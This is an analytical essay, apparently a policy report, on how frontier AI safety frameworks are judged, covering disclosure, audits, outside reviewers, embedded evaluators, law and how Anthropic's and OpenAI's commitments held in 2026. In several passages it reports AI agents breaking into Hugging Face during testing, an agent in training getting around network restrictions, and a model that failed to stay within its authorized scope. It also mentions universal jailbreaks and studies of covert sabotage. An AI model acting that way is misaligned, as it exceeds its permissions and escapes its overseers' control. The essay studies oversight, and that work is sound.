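But the omitted details are sometimes the ones a reader needs to judge a company's decision. OpenAI decided that the six universal jailbreaks didn't have to delay the launch, partly because of their "nature", which it didn't describe. The jailbreaks may have needed so many attempts that staff would have caught anyone using them, or OpenAI may have been too optimistic. Without a description, outsiders can't tell whether the decision was sound.

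A company can publish a lot without helping attackers. It could report how many routes lead to the model, what share of conversations the classifier screens, how many tests failed, and how long repairs took. It could describe a jailbreak once that jailbreak no longer works on any of its models. Under its 2025 framework, OpenAI may also redact information to protect intellectual property, which is a weaker reason for withholding a test result that bears on public safety.

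The company could let an outside reviewer read both the full report and the published version, then state publicly whether the missing parts would change a reader's conclusion. It could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report at launch, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone edits it. An investigator who obtained the full report a year later could then confirm that nobody had changed it since launch, even if it had never been made public.

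Disclosure also carries a legal risk for the company. In the Midas Project's view, some of the best evidence against OpenAI was its own admission about its internal monitoring. OpenAI would have been harder to accuse if it had left that admission out. A regulator that wants candid reports should probably penalize concealment more heavily than self-reported shortcomings.

### Compliance reviews and audits

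*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues that an independent party should assess whether a company follows its own framework. Anthropic and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, had already committed to commissioning such reviews. The paper distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which examine whether the framework and the company's implementation of it are good enough for the risks.

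A reviewer can check compliance with a prescribed safeguard without judging whether the safeguard is adequate. For example, a reviewer can confirm that a classifier runs on the partner's service without deciding whether a classifier is enough. Broad outcome standards don't allow this separation. To find out whether OpenAI kept a promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk, a reviewer has to judge what is sufficient. A reviewer who checked only that OpenAI's advisers met and approved the safeguards would not catch a careless approval.

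An earlier proposal, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), recommends grading frameworks from A to F on seven criteria, such as credibility and robustness, and lists 21 indicators that make the criteria more concrete. It suggests three ways to grade them: surveys of outside researchers, Delphi studies (in which experts grade, discuss their reasons, and can then change their grades), and audits. Only auditors would get confidential information and access to key staff. The proposal acknowledges that many of its criteria are hard to measure objectively, so two auditors with the same documents could still give different grades.

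*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers third-party assessment of a company's safety and security practices, which is broader than testing its models. The contributors came from more than two dozen organizations, including METR, Apollo Research and the product-testing company UL Solutions. The broader scope is important because the worst gaps described here, such as the contractors' unscreened traffic, came from how a company ran its systems. Someone who tested only the model could easily have missed them.

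The same kind of access could probably settle the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, but outsiders would get it only if OpenAI agreed or was legally compelled to grant it. To find out what OpenAI meant by the disputed row, a reviewer would need drafts of the framework, its safety advisers' records, and interviews with the staff who prepared the launch. OpenAI's framework commits it to documenting the advisers' decisions and reasoning, so many of these records should exist. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if a 2025 draft made the safeguards conditional on autonomy, and hard to believe if staff had started a misalignment report and dropped it as the launch approached.

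To find out whether the model had long-range autonomy, the reviewer would need access to the model without its usual refusals, enough computing power for runs lasting days, and a pass mark both sides accepted beforehand. The reviewer could then publish the draft's wording and the test score without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

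## Who decides whether safeguards are sufficient

The choice of reviewer matters much more for a safety case than for a requirement to keep logs for 30 days, because two experts may disagree about the same safety case, while two people checking whether a company keeps its logs that long will almost always agree.

Suppose a company's safeguards are inadequate and it can ask any of five reviewers to approve them. Under a precise rule, each reviewer has a 1 percent chance of approving them by mistake. Under a standard such as "a strong argument", each has a 20 percent chance. (These figures are invented, and they assume that the reviewers make their mistakes independently.)

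chance that at least one of the five approves = 1 − (1 − chance that each approves)^5

This comes to about 5 percent under the precise rule and 67 percent under the loose one. Being free to choose a judge therefore helps a company far more when the rule is loose. In practice, companies seldom need to look for a favorable judge, because most judge their own safeguards.

### Executives and boards

At Anthropic, staff experts draft a Risk Report and collect comments on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment" and decide what to develop or release. They need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision. Otherwise, they inform both afterwards.

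The Officer also proposes changes to the policy, decides what its unclear passages mean, and receives reports that the company has broken it. Staff can send these reports to someone else, and any that concern the Officer must go to a board member. This arrangement lets someone who knows the policy well decide quickly, but it leaves few people able to overrule the Officer.

Anthropic changed the process several times in 2026. In April it let the Trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed its promise to share the complete report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted version for the rest. Anthropic had also promised comments from "separate internal reviewers" in version 3.0, but in version 3.4 it promises only to solicit "comprehensive internal feedback".

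In May Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons. According to The Next Web, the wording went from AI that could "significantly help" attackers to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its August report, Anthropic accepted that its models may give relevant attackers significant help but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, it might have had to conclude that they did. Anthropic said the new wording better matches the threat that concerns it, which may well be true. But the executives who judge whether a model has crossed a threshold also propose changes to that threshold, subject to the board's approval.

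Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. Claude can read hundreds of pages quickly, including passages the public can't see. But it is Anthropic's own model and a version of the product under assessment, so its approval is worth little unless people check its reasoning.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of employees reviews the evidence about a model and its safeguards. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who make the decisions, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can examine those decisions, and the board can reverse them. Because the advisory group can only recommend, it has less power than the senior staff who can each veto a training run under OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines.

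OpenAI kept this arrangement in its 2026 governance framework and added a role for the board of its Irish subsidiary, which oversees risk for the purposes of EU law. The company "may" ask outside experts whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it doesn't have to.

All these people can see nearly everything and can stop a launch faster than any outsider listed below. But they work for, or oversee, a company that loses money when a launch is late. GovAI concluded that Anthropic would "effectively be grading its own homework" until independent review became more common. It suggested that the company could at least require board approval before releasing models above a certain capability level.

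### Outside reviewers of Anthropic's reports

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy required outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model and its public version left out so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. "Highly capable" meant able to double the pace of AI progress, so a model that helped beginners make biological weapons wouldn't trigger a review unless it was also very good at AI research.

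The Trust can now request a review in other cases. It didn't request one for the August report, and Mowshowitz wrote that if he were the Trust, he would at least request one next time.

Even a compulsory review can come too late to affect the decision. Reviewers get the report after the two executives have approved it, within a week of when the board and the Trust do. Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. They can publicly criticize the report and the company's conduct, as long as they protect confidential information, but they can't delay a launch. Anthropic hopes that reviewers will eventually finish before the board sees the report.

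Anthropic also commissions a compliance review about once a year, which covers its main procedures and "not substantive outcomes". Anthropic disclosed that its own review in 2024 found two problems: the round of tests that ran three days late, and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as having it reason step by step. A procedural reviewer would catch the delay, but if the policy required only that the tests take place, the reviewer might miss the weak tests, which were more likely than the delay to hide a dangerous ability.

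Anthropic has also sought outside reviews that its policy didn't require. METR published the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, in October 2025. The following March, METR (2026) reviewed two successive versions of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the second version.

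The most critical review came in May, when METR (2026) found that the evidence in Anthropic's report didn't adequately support its claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey about the use of the model, and its summary counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported that conclusion.

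METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR had that the public did not: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

Anthropic passed in May if the standard was low risk, but failed if it was a strong written argument. A reviewer with binding authority would have had to choose between sending the report back and letting the model stay on sale while Anthropic repaired the argument. METR didn't have to choose, because Opus 4.6 was already on sale and METR couldn't withdraw it.

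### Evaluators with desks inside the company

Some outside evaluators now work in the developers' offices. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company computers and the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

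Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can demand redactions in narrow categories it defined beforehand, and METR can tell the public whether it thinks they were justified. Other evaluators have fewer rights. appdated's *Transparenz versus Geschäftsgeheimnisse* describes three tiers of access and says the biosecurity group SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

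Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank examiner reports to an agency that can order the bank to change, while METR can only publish its findings.

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

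| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months; restrictions on interviewing staff and on publishing what they say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a broader study of monitoring still depends on agreement about its scope |
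| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of how models behave after training | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's publication terms for outside evaluators are better than critics sometimes suggest. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's agreement, which lets OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises independent findings for both the public and OpenAI.

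The rule on conversations is harder to defend. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that somebody switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule keeps rumours and misunderstandings out of the reports but also gives OpenAI a say over evidence from its own staff.

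Critics complained mostly about access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mother Jones, whose parent organization is suing OpenAI, objected that the company can approve members of some of the assessment teams (*OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

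Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of Altman's pledge, and the published terms support his view. He also noticed that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. None of them is responsible for deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient for release, either. Their reports could still influence that decision, since OpenAI intends the reports to complement its safety cases.

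### What governments may decide

Most American laws on frontier AI let officials punish a developer for breaking its own promises. The EU's AI Act also lets EU officials judge the safeguards themselves.

| Legal basis | Can someone find the safeguards inadequate? | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Orders to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it; fines |
| California's SB 53 | Not directly; the law covers broken frameworks, missing documents and false statements | Up to $1 million per violation |
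| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Not directly; its approach is close to California's | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
| California's general law on nuisance and unfair competition | Yes, a court can | Orders to change practices; penalties |
| White House accord | Outside assessors can give an opinion | No legal penalty |

Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. If its evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission can require the developer to reduce that risk. It can also restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

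An official could therefore tell the company in the weapons example that its classifier isn't good enough, even if the company had followed its own policy exactly. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is better suited to a weak safeguard in a released product than to an escape from an internal test.

SB 53 lets developers choose their own plans, so California's attorney general can't use the law to challenge a framework for requiring too little. But a developer can make the sufficiency of its safeguards a legal question by promising a result, as OpenAI did with "acceptable levels" of risk in its 2026 framework. To prove that OpenAI had broken this promise, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the risk was unacceptable. OpenAI would probably respond that it had promised only to judge whether the risk was acceptable, and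 had done so.

In 2025, New York's legislature went further than California's by passing a version of the RAISE Act that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban would have required someone to judge whether safeguards were adequate. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act much closer to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

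On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under older law over the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he argues that OpenAI's failure to secure and monitor its testing created a public nuisance and violated the state's unfair competition law. The state wants remedies including monitoring, secure testing environments and penalties of $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*). OpenAI replied that California is singling it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

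Any judgment in the case would come long after the break-in. The court could rule on whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, although no AI statute specified how good they had to be. It could also avoid that question. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety promises were deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026), and a judge could decide that by comparing the promises with the company's conduct.

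The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, includes a promise of outside assessment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI saying that its four agreements support that promise. But NDTV Profit described the accord as voluntary and legally unenforceable, so the accord wouldn't legally oblige a company to act if an assessor found its safeguards inadequate.

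Two California bills introduced in 2025 proposed other approaches. Under SB 813, the state would approve private organizations to certify developers, giving them a defence against some lawsuits. These organizations would judge safeguards directly, but developers could choose the most lenient one, as New Zealand's builders could with private certifiers. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but did not specify how safe a model had to be.

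Developers are also trying to shape what any future federal judge of safeguards could do. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that a draft bill Anthropic had shared with Congress would set an enormously high bar for the government to block an AI company's systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin's criticisms at length. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

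### Choosing and paying the judge

An outside reviewer has no stake in the launch, but one chosen by the company may have other reasons to be lenient. Anthropic excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company and reviewers whose success depends entirely on working with AI developers. This removes the clearest conflicts of interest, but a nonprofit that takes no money from the company could still worry about losing access to the next model if its reports are harsh.

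Payment can distort judgment even when the standard is a precise number. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

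An AI version of the Gujarat scheme could have developers pay into a fund from which a public body hires reviewers. Random assignment would be difficult, because few organizations can do the work and developers worry about exposing secrets. But the public body, rather than the developer, could still choose from a short list of qualified teams. Someone judging a safety case has far more room for leniency than the Gujarat auditors, who measured pollution in smoke and water, so the source of the reviewer's pay probably matters at least as much.

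Companies can fairly object that outsiders know less about their models. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers had six days in total on site at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". More time and access would help, and a reviewer can be useful without knowing as much as the developer. METR could see that Anthropic had miscounted a survey answer because it understood the survey, and it didn't have to rebuild Opus 4.6 to do so. But a reviewer who can find a flaw may still be unable to say whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

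A stronger objection is that review delays releases. If every launch had to wait 30 days for a review, a developer with frequent releases would spend much of the year waiting, and its competitors might not have to. Reviewers already on site could start before the model is finished. The company could also release the model to vetted customers first and to everyone else after the review. Staged release would work for the company with the broken classifier, which could keep selling to laboratories while an outsider checked how fast its staff close attackers' accounts. It wouldn't help with dangers that arise during training, when the developer may have only minutes to decide whether to stop.

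An outside reviewer can also make a company less careful. Managers may treat approval as proof of safety, and staff with doubts may assume that the reviewer has already addressed their concerns. QinetiQ's support for the Nimrod aircraft's safety case carried this risk. A developer should therefore remain responsible for harm after a reviewer has approved its safeguards, which is a reason to be wary of SB 813's defence against lawsuits.

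### Testing whether outside judges change decisions

METR's reviews usefully led Anthropic to plan changes to its reports, but there is no public sign that the reviews changed what Anthropic released or how it protected a model. To find out whether reviews have that effect, a company could write down its intended decision, including the release date, customers and safeguards, before the reviewers report. It could give a sealed copy to a regulator, who would later compare it with what the company did.

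Suppose five developers each launch two models a year and have reviewers assess every launch decision. If reviewers changed 30 percent of decisions on average, the chance of no changes in ten launches would be about 3 percent (0.7^10 ≈ 0.03). A year without changes would suggest that the reviewers had less influence than that, or that the companies had already fixed whatever they expected the reviewers to find.

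A regulator could tell these explanations apart by having a second team examine the same safeguards in secret. If that team found serious faults that the official reviewers had missed, the reviewers were too weak or too lenient. If the reviewers had reported the faults and the company had launched anyway, the reviewers' competence wouldn't be the problem, and the regulator would have good reason to let them delay a launch.

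## How each kind of standard held when it became costly

When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, published a personal account of the old version's effects inside the company. He also predicted that no leading AI company would pause or significantly slow down alone because of such a policy. Within nine months, OpenAI had suspended training and shelved a planned release, and Anthropic had put off training its next model. Whether these events prove him wrong depends on how much the policies contributed to them.

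### What the old targets did inside Anthropic

Karnofsky's best example of a successful target is resistance to jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have got as far without something very like its policy. Researchers worked on classifiers largely because of the policy, but much of the rest of the company had to help. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints about blocked questions, decide which customers to exempt, and get partners to run the same safeguards. Many of these people were busy and disagreed about the danger. A public goal that leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate, although Karnofsky wasn't sure that the result justified the effort.

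Anthropic's public report on these safeguards also helped keep them in place. When someone proposed loosening one, colleagues often pointed out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

The goals for higher capability levels had the opposite effect. Anthropic had written little about them, but people generally took them to require protection against state-backed hackers. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those levels within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope for more time, but they no longer had the urgency they had brought to the classifier work.

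These goals could also bias the measurements. If Anthropic found that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require a pause or slowdown, which Karnofsky thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous ability, though he didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable decisions. The evidence for one decision about a lower threshold was thin. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its first threshold for automating AI research, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. METR found that this judgment relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

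Karnofsky concluded that a target should be ambitious, achievable and robustly beneficial, meaning it should still look like a good use of people's time if circumstances change. Anthropic had set its old targets by working out what would make the risk low, without first establishing that anyone could meet them.

He has a stake in the matter. He helped devise these policies, led the rewrite, works for Anthropic, and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. His description of the pressure on risk assessments embarrasses the company, which makes it more believable, but it is also his main argument for the change he wanted.

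His examples show the effect of a target's difficulty more than the effect of its wording. The jailbreak target and the higher-level goals were both outcome standards, and the important difference was that Anthropic could reach the jailbreak target in a year or two. If a company sets only achievable targets, meeting them also doesn't show whether its models are safe enough. If no achievable safeguard is sufficient, the old method of setting targets at least requires the company to stop.

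### Goals in place of conditions

Karnofsky thought the old policy was meant to recommend what would make AI safe worldwide, assess Anthropic's own risks and motivate its staff, all with one set of requirements. Version 3.0 separated these jobs. The recommendations became advice for the whole industry, the risk assessment moved to regular Risk Reports, and the Frontier Safety Roadmap was meant to motivate staff. Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals "not hard commitments" but public goals against which it will grade its progress.

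Anthropic still makes some promises regardless of what rivals do. According to GovAI, these include keeping at least its ASL-3 protections for models that pass the chemical and biological thresholds, and pursuing the relevant roadmap goals once AI automates research. But Anthropic removed its previous policy's general rule that it could deploy or even store a model that had passed a threshold only if the required safeguards were in place. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

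Anthropic withdrew the promise before it had forced the company to stop anything. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, "has not yet arisen". Karnofsky preferred to act early because he thought that if Anthropic waited until the last moment, other developers would learn that they could drop such promises as soon as keeping them became inconvenient.

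Anthropic has met at least one of its roadmap goals. In February it had only "moderate confidence" that its planned internal red team would outperform its bug bounties by January 2027, but its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October. This supports Karnofsky's view that staff will work hard for a public goal without the threat of a pause. It is a fairly easy test of that view, though, because Anthropic chose a goal it expected to reach and reaching it didn't delay a product.

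### Whether the old policy was a commitment

In his post on the broken promises, Mowshowitz asked how much Anthropic had benefited from people believing them. He thought many people had relied on them when making important decisions, and he called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Forum commenters objected more generally that if Anthropic's leaders could rewrite the conditions for a pause whenever they thought pausing was a bad idea, the leaders' opinion was the only condition that mattered. One commenter said employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Another argued that the if-then structure was the policy's main purpose, so removing it couldn't count as routine maintenance.

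Karnofsky replied that Anthropic had always kept the right to revise the policy, and that he had expected a first attempt to change drastically. He had hoped these policies would improve safeguards and prepare the way for regulation, and had never seen a voluntary pause as a core goal. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression.

He also pointed out that METR's original 2023 proposal for such policies included an escape clause. But a company using that clause was supposed to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, so readers could reasonably expect a public warning before the promise lapsed. Because Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance, it no longer had to give that warning, although it now promises to publish its reasons if it proceeds when risks are high.

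Karnofsky doubts that the warning would have worked. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections because it couldn't show that the risk was low. Nine months later, despite a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expects to be in this "grey zone" for a long time, and thinks a company that stopped on its own while in it would seem to be raising a false alarm.

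This is a serious argument against promising to pause alone. It is a weaker argument for lightening the consequences of crossing a threshold. If the prospect of losses from a pause distorts a company's measurements, the company could hand the measuring to someone who wouldn't bear those losses.

Mowshowitz cites a test of the new arrangement proposed by Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst. If Anthropic doesn't meet the standards it recommends for everyone, at least while it is in the lead, Wildeford would consider voluntary self-governance largely a failure.

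### OpenAI's promise to halt

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model that reached the Critical threshold until the company had specified the safeguards. That promise was still in place on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face less than a month earlier.

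OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new, stronger controls. On 18 August it said it had also suspended, for two weeks, the reinforcement learning that prepared its latest models for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reported that the pause in training lasted a little more than two weeks. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began giving the model to selected organizations. The version for the general public refuses advanced cybersecurity requests.

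Some of the requirements behind these decisions were more than a year old, while OpenAI wrote others during the episode.

| Requirement | When OpenAI wrote it | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development at the Critical level until the safeguards are specified | April 2025 | Paused part of the work on Astra |
| "Sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release | April 2025 | Added controls, then released Astra with limits |
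| Meet stronger controls for internal work on Astra | August 2026 | Paused the work that fell short |
| Document the safety of a training run before continuing it | September 2026 | Proposed this as a standard for all developers after Astra's release |
| Stay within authorized scope | No published pass mark | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. The company has treated other models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. If the same applies here, the promise took effect by 7 August, but OpenAI stopped only the work that didn't meet its new controls. It could reply that these controls were the safeguards it had promised to specify, so work that met them could continue. If the promise took effect only with the formal classification on 1 September, it may not have halted any work, because the controls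 already existed.

On either reading, OpenAI decided what its promise required while it had a valuable model waiting, which is the situation that people who favour lists of safeguards want to avoid. In OpenAI's defence, it set a standard that some of its own work failed to meet, which a company looking for a loophole would be unlikely to do. The 2025 promise may also have made it easier for safety staff to argue for a pause. But after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had strong reasons to stop and tighten its security whatever the framework required.

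The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra depended even less on a published rule. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's 2025 framework describes safeguards against a misaligned model but doesn't set a minimum score for staying within scope. OpenAI was already pausing much of its work with its most capable models because an agent in training had got around its network restrictions on 20 September.

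The decision put OpenAI at a disadvantage because its competitors kept releasing models. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of a critical news article. OpenAI gave up its release even though it was not required to do so under any published number.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

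On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's own statement on the matter is most likely a passage in the share prospectus it amended on 10 November. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traced how the passage and the events around it developed:

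- 26 October: Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards.
- 2 November: it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research.
- 9 November: in the safety report for Claude Mythos 5.2, it concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
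- 10 November: it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The company can meet this threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is automating the research. In Anthropic's example, normal progress means that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

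normal year: 3 × 3 = 9

year at double the pace: 9 × 9 = 81

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the unredacted figures, which in this example would mean a gain of about 76 times instead of 81 (9^1.97 ≈ 76). Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company hadn't crossed the threshold by mid-July. When a large consequence depends on a gap this small, assessors can easily reach the answer they prefer.

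Karnofsky says a finding of this kind would have required a pause or slowdown under the old policy. The new policy required much less, and Anthropic announced the finding before concluding that any released model qualified. This fits his prediction that companies would assess risk more honestly if bad news had milder consequences for them. But the announcement came in a prospectus, where hiding an important fact from investors can lead to lawsuits. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so securities law may explain the company's candour better than the new wording does.

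The finding about Mythos 5.2 also suggests that greater honesty is not the whole explanation. Mowshowitz objected to the finding in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* because METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. That estimate was for a different internal model, but he considered the two reasonably close. Anthropic's promises about matching or waiting for competitors apply to "highly capable" models, so saying that a particular model has crossed the line may still be more burdensome for the company than saying that it expects to cross the line.

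### What the policy required, and what Anthropic did

Anthropic had planned logs, security projects and an internal red team for this threshold. It also intended to assess its models' alignment systematically, partly by examining their internal workings, and to report on all of this, with at least one outside review.

Anthropic had finished the red-team exercise a month before it declared the threshold met. According to Zinner, it said in the amended prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. None of the five plans requires Anthropic to finish it before training or releasing another model. The stricter recommendations, such as a strong argument that even an employee with full access couldn't cause a catastrophe, are for the industry as a whole.

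Yet Anthropic did slow down. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause would last until the company was better at detecting misuse. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable.

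Anthropic told investors on 26 October that it was delaying the training run by more than a month. This was before the formal finding on the threshold, so the delay wasn't a response to that finding. Amodei presented the measures as first steps towards legislation he wants Congress to pass, and said no incident had triggered the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" for a race in which leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

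Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can tell when training starts, and that Anthropic will decide for itself when it is ready. The prospectus is some evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic had released two new versions of its most capable model on 9 November, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade, so the delay didn't cost it those sales. Its shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day.

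### How much the wording mattered

The narrow form of Karnofsky's prediction still holds. Companies slowed down in 2026, but a written promise to stop plausibly played a part only in OpenAI's August pause. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February and then delayed a training run that its new policy allowed it to start. The forum commenters were therefore right that the leaders' opinion mattered most, but in November that opinion led to more caution than the company's policy required.

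Amodei has since made a similar promise. On the day of the share listing, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe and will remain under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). He gave this broad outcome standard in a speech and set no threshold, deadline or outside judge for it. In his November essay, Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz saw no explanation of why Amodei thought he would notice the danger in time.

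Such a promise also depends on leaders continuing to think the sacrifice is worthwhile. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (October 2026), Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan centered on having AI improve AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it didn't achieve this. The company now also answers to outside shareholders. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) puts the amount it raised at more than $81 billion. Hiscott and Hendrycks's organization, the Center for AI Safety, had led a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking the day before, so in November the company was also under pressure to look careful.

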